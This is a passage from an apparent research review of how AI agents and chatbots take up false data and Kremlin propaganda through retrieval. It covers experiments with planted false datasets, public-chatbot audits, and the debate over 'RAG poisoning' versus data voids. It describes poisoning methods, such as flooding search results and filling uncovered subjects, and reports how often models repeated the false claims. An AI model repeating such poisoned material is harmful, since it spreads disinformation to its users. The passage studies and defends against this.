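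Gyevnár and colleagues conclude that prompts change what an agent retrieves but not what it recognises as false. The figures support the claim about recognition better than the claim about retrieval. With the one-sentence prompt, about 68% of the runs that retrieved the dataset ended in the false conclusion. If that share had stayed the same with the critical prompts, the drop in retrieval would have reduced false conclusions only from 61.3% to about 52%, so most of the improvement came after retrieval. In some runs, the agents set the dataset aside because it had not been peer reviewed or did not suit the method the prompt asked for. The critical prompts also asked somewhat different questions. The hiring prompt asked how researchers define fairness, and a table of callback rates is less useful for answering that.

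A more specific procedure worked much better. The researchers told the agents to look for publications that cite a dataset, check its downloads and other signs of use, look for statistical anomalies, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated it. With this audit, no report presented the false findings without a caveat, and detection rose to 77.3%. The agents found the false dataset about as often as before but used it in only 40.0% of runs. Comparison with other datasets was the best predictor of a high risk score. Unlike the Verify prompt in *FutureBench*, this audit has agents check a source against outside evidence. In three runs, however, agents using the audit wrongly advised against genuine datasets.

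The retrieval rate may not carry over to the open web. To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept the datasets in private repositories and told the agents to use the special search tool before searching more widely. The tool also returned many other datasets, so the agents still had to choose, but an attacker's upload might be harder to find in an ordinary search. All five topics are also socially contested, so the agents may have had weaker expectations about the right answer than they would in physics or medicine.

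### Audits of public chatbots

Several organisations have tested whether public chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested them on false narratives from the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in large numbers. Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, repeated these narratives 33% of the time, according to the Czech bloggers Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka (2026) in *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence*.

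InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study in which the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. The questions were about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organisation founded by the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. In one case, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power plants, and cited the foundation as its source.

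The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news outlets had barely covered. The models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their answers (128 each). These rates include claims that are disputed but not shown to be false.

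Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to content from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This finding doesn't measure whether chatbots adopt false answers, because a chatbot can provide such content while accurately describing it as propaganda.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier audits overstated how readily chatbots spread Kremlin propaganda, mainly because they tested only a few models on a small number of questions. Using an automated system for larger tests, they found that leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat or cite this propaganda than previous work suggests. This held for questions about specific Kremlin narratives, and even more for general questions about Ukraine. When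 the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

These results don't necessarily conflict. GDI deliberately chose subjects with little reliable coverage, where a high rate is most likely, while general questions about Ukraine have thousands of good sources. A rate of 70% on poorly covered subjects is weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive propaganda, and a low average doesn't rule out a serious problem on obscure subjects.

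### Manipulation or missing sources

The organisations also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard's audit describes a deliberate campaign to influence AI systems by flooding search results, and Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on credible-looking sites. GDI emphasises data voids, subjects on which a search finds few or no reliable pages. On this view, a chatbot repeats the propaganda because its search found nothing better.

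Both explanations can be true of the same answer. GDI itself points out that propagandists can create a void by inventing a story that no news outlet has covered, and then fill it themselves. An author's intentions don't change the text the model reads. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If the main problem is a known network of sites, a search system can exclude them, as GDI proposes. If reliable sources are missing, excluding the sites leaves the model with no evidence, so it would have to decline or answer from memory.

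The experiments make the data-void explanation plausible. In the health study, GPT-4.1 almost always gave the wrong answer when a Liar document was its only source, and did much better when helpful documents outnumbered false ones. But this doesn't show that a void caused any particular answer from a public chatbot. To test that, an auditor could publish or find reliable pages on some of the neglected subjects but not others, and compare the answers once search engines had indexed the pages.

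An audit can establish that a named product gave a false answer to a specific question on a specific date. A link in the answer to a page on a propaganda site is good evidence that the system retrieved the page, but weaker evidence that the page determined the answer. The model may have learned the claim in training or taken it from another retrieved page that it did not cite. Auditors usually can't see all the retrieved documents or the company's instructions to the model, so they also can't tell whether a document-first instruction contributed.

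The same model can behave differently in different products. *PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to check claims about three scientific papers. The models failed 12 to 18% of the time when given links to the papers through the public web interfaces, but only 1 to 3% of the time when given the full text through an API. The web versions often retrieved many more sources than the user had asked for. The two setups differed in both interface and access to the text, but the comparison shows that a chatbot's failure may come from its search system rather than its language model.

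The companies that run chatbots could investigate individual cases much more directly. They could take a stored question and its retrieved pages, remove the suspected page, and rerun the model several times with the same instructions, as Dahal and Xiong did in the laboratory. Outside auditors can't do this unless the companies give them access to those records.
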